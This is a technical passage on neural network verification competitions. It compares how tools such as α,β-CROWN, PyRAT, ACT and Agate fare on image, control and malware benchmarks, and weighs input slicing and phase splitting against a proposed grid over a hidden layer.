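The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The organisers of these two sets removed every query that a basic linear bound could prove, so the zeros for SuperSimple partly reflect this selection. The 266 proofs by α,β-CROWN on these sets therefore required more than basic bounds. Besides splitting, α,β-CROWN had the extra inequalities and a GPU, which SuperSimple lacked.

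The largest network in the competition was VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. The queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, so some have very few free dimensions, which makes the result less impressive than the network's size suggests.

#### What remains open

Many queries about much smaller networks are still too hard. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the sets, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six convolutional networks trained for provable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries (5%) timed out. On a wide CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255, 14% timed out. Kaulen then chose 60 queries for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and no other verifier settled more than 33.

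Verifiers have not proved any properties for some types of network. For example, the traffic sign set has 45 queries about networks that round internal values to 1 or −1, and the verifiers found up to 36 counterexamples but no proofs.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about vision transformers, while the next best verifier reported 123. This result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The benchmark's proposers removed queries with counterexamples that a strong search could find, so a verifier that wrongly reports a proof is unlikely to lose points on this set. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

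More unstable neurons can make a query harder even if the function and the allowed inputs stay the same. ReluSplitter is a tool that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same outputs. In a set of 120 queries that includes such rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120, PyRAT 94 and SuperSimple 52.

#### Which tools use which split

PyRAT slices the inputs for smaller networks and problems, and splits on phases in larger ReLU networks. Input slicing had added nothing to its 8 proofs in 100 queries on CIFAR-100. In the 2026 competition, PyRAT proved 88 of 200 CIFAR-100 properties. The two results are not directly comparable, because the queries and tool version may differ, but the increase is large. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, combines both kinds of split on the same query. In 2020, Wu and colleagues tried a rule that used input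 slicing for ACAS Xu and phase splitting for images. It gave 458 proofs, compared with 453 for phase splitting alone.

None of the descriptions gives an exact number of inputs at which to switch. α,β-CROWN slices inputs on control problems such as ACAS Xu, but its entry in the competition report gives no rule either.

Agate, a new verifier by David Shriver, shows what input slicing achieves with plain interval arithmetic. It proved 254 properties, 247 of them on ACAS Xu and on a language benchmark with 30 inputs. It proved none on any of the image sets it entered. On one set of malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, Agate proved nothing, while SuperSimple proved 120 of 150 properties without any splitting. Better bounds were worth far more than slices there. Agate is an early version, however, and also proved nothing on some problems with only four or six inputs. (A bug invalidated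 its counterexamples, but that does not affect the number of proofs.)

### Consequences for slicing a layer

These results support the main intuition behind Lahav and Katz's proposal. On image networks, splitting on hidden neurons usually helps more than splitting on pixels, provided the verifier chooses the neurons well and can check each case quickly.

They do not show that a grid over a whole layer would work. A grid that cuts each of 20 neurons once has about a million slices, whether or not the proof needs them all. If the cuts are at zero, each slice is a combination of 20 phases. A verifier that splits on the same neurons one at a time can stop as soon as the bounds are good enough, and it can split on different neurons in different branches. It never needs more cases than the grid has slices, and usually needs fewer. For proofs, phase splitting already offers most of what such a grid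 could.

A finer grid can cut an active neuron's range at points other than zero, which phase splitting cannot do directly. Suppose a neuron's output r lies between 0 and 10, and a neuron in the next layer computes r − 5. Cutting r at 5 fixes the later neuron's phase, but a phase split on that neuron makes the same cut, so the grid's advantage is small in simple cases. It could be larger when a cut narrows the ranges of many later neurons without fixing any of their phases.

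Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no phases, so networks that use them need cuts at points other than zero. α,β-CROWN handles these networks with an extension called GenBaB, which cuts the range of a neuron's input at a chosen point. This is closer to intermediate-layer slicing than an ordinary phase split is, but it still cuts selected neurons one at a time and keeps the whole network. None of the thirteen tool descriptions in the 2026 competition mentions a grid over a hidden layer.

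The comparisons also provide little evidence about faster evaluation, the original purpose of the proposal, because a verifier can discard its cases once it has a proof, while a faster program has to store its simplified suffixes. Such a program could store a tree of phase splits instead of the grid, since running the prefix determines the phases at the sliced layer.

Phase splitting would be a strong baseline for a grid on the narrow MNIST networks that Wu and colleagues used. In 2020, Marabou's best configuration, which splits on phases, settled 214 of the 300 queries on these networks. Newer verifiers would probably settle more, so a fair test would compare a grid over one layer with a current phase-splitting verifier, using the same bounds for both.
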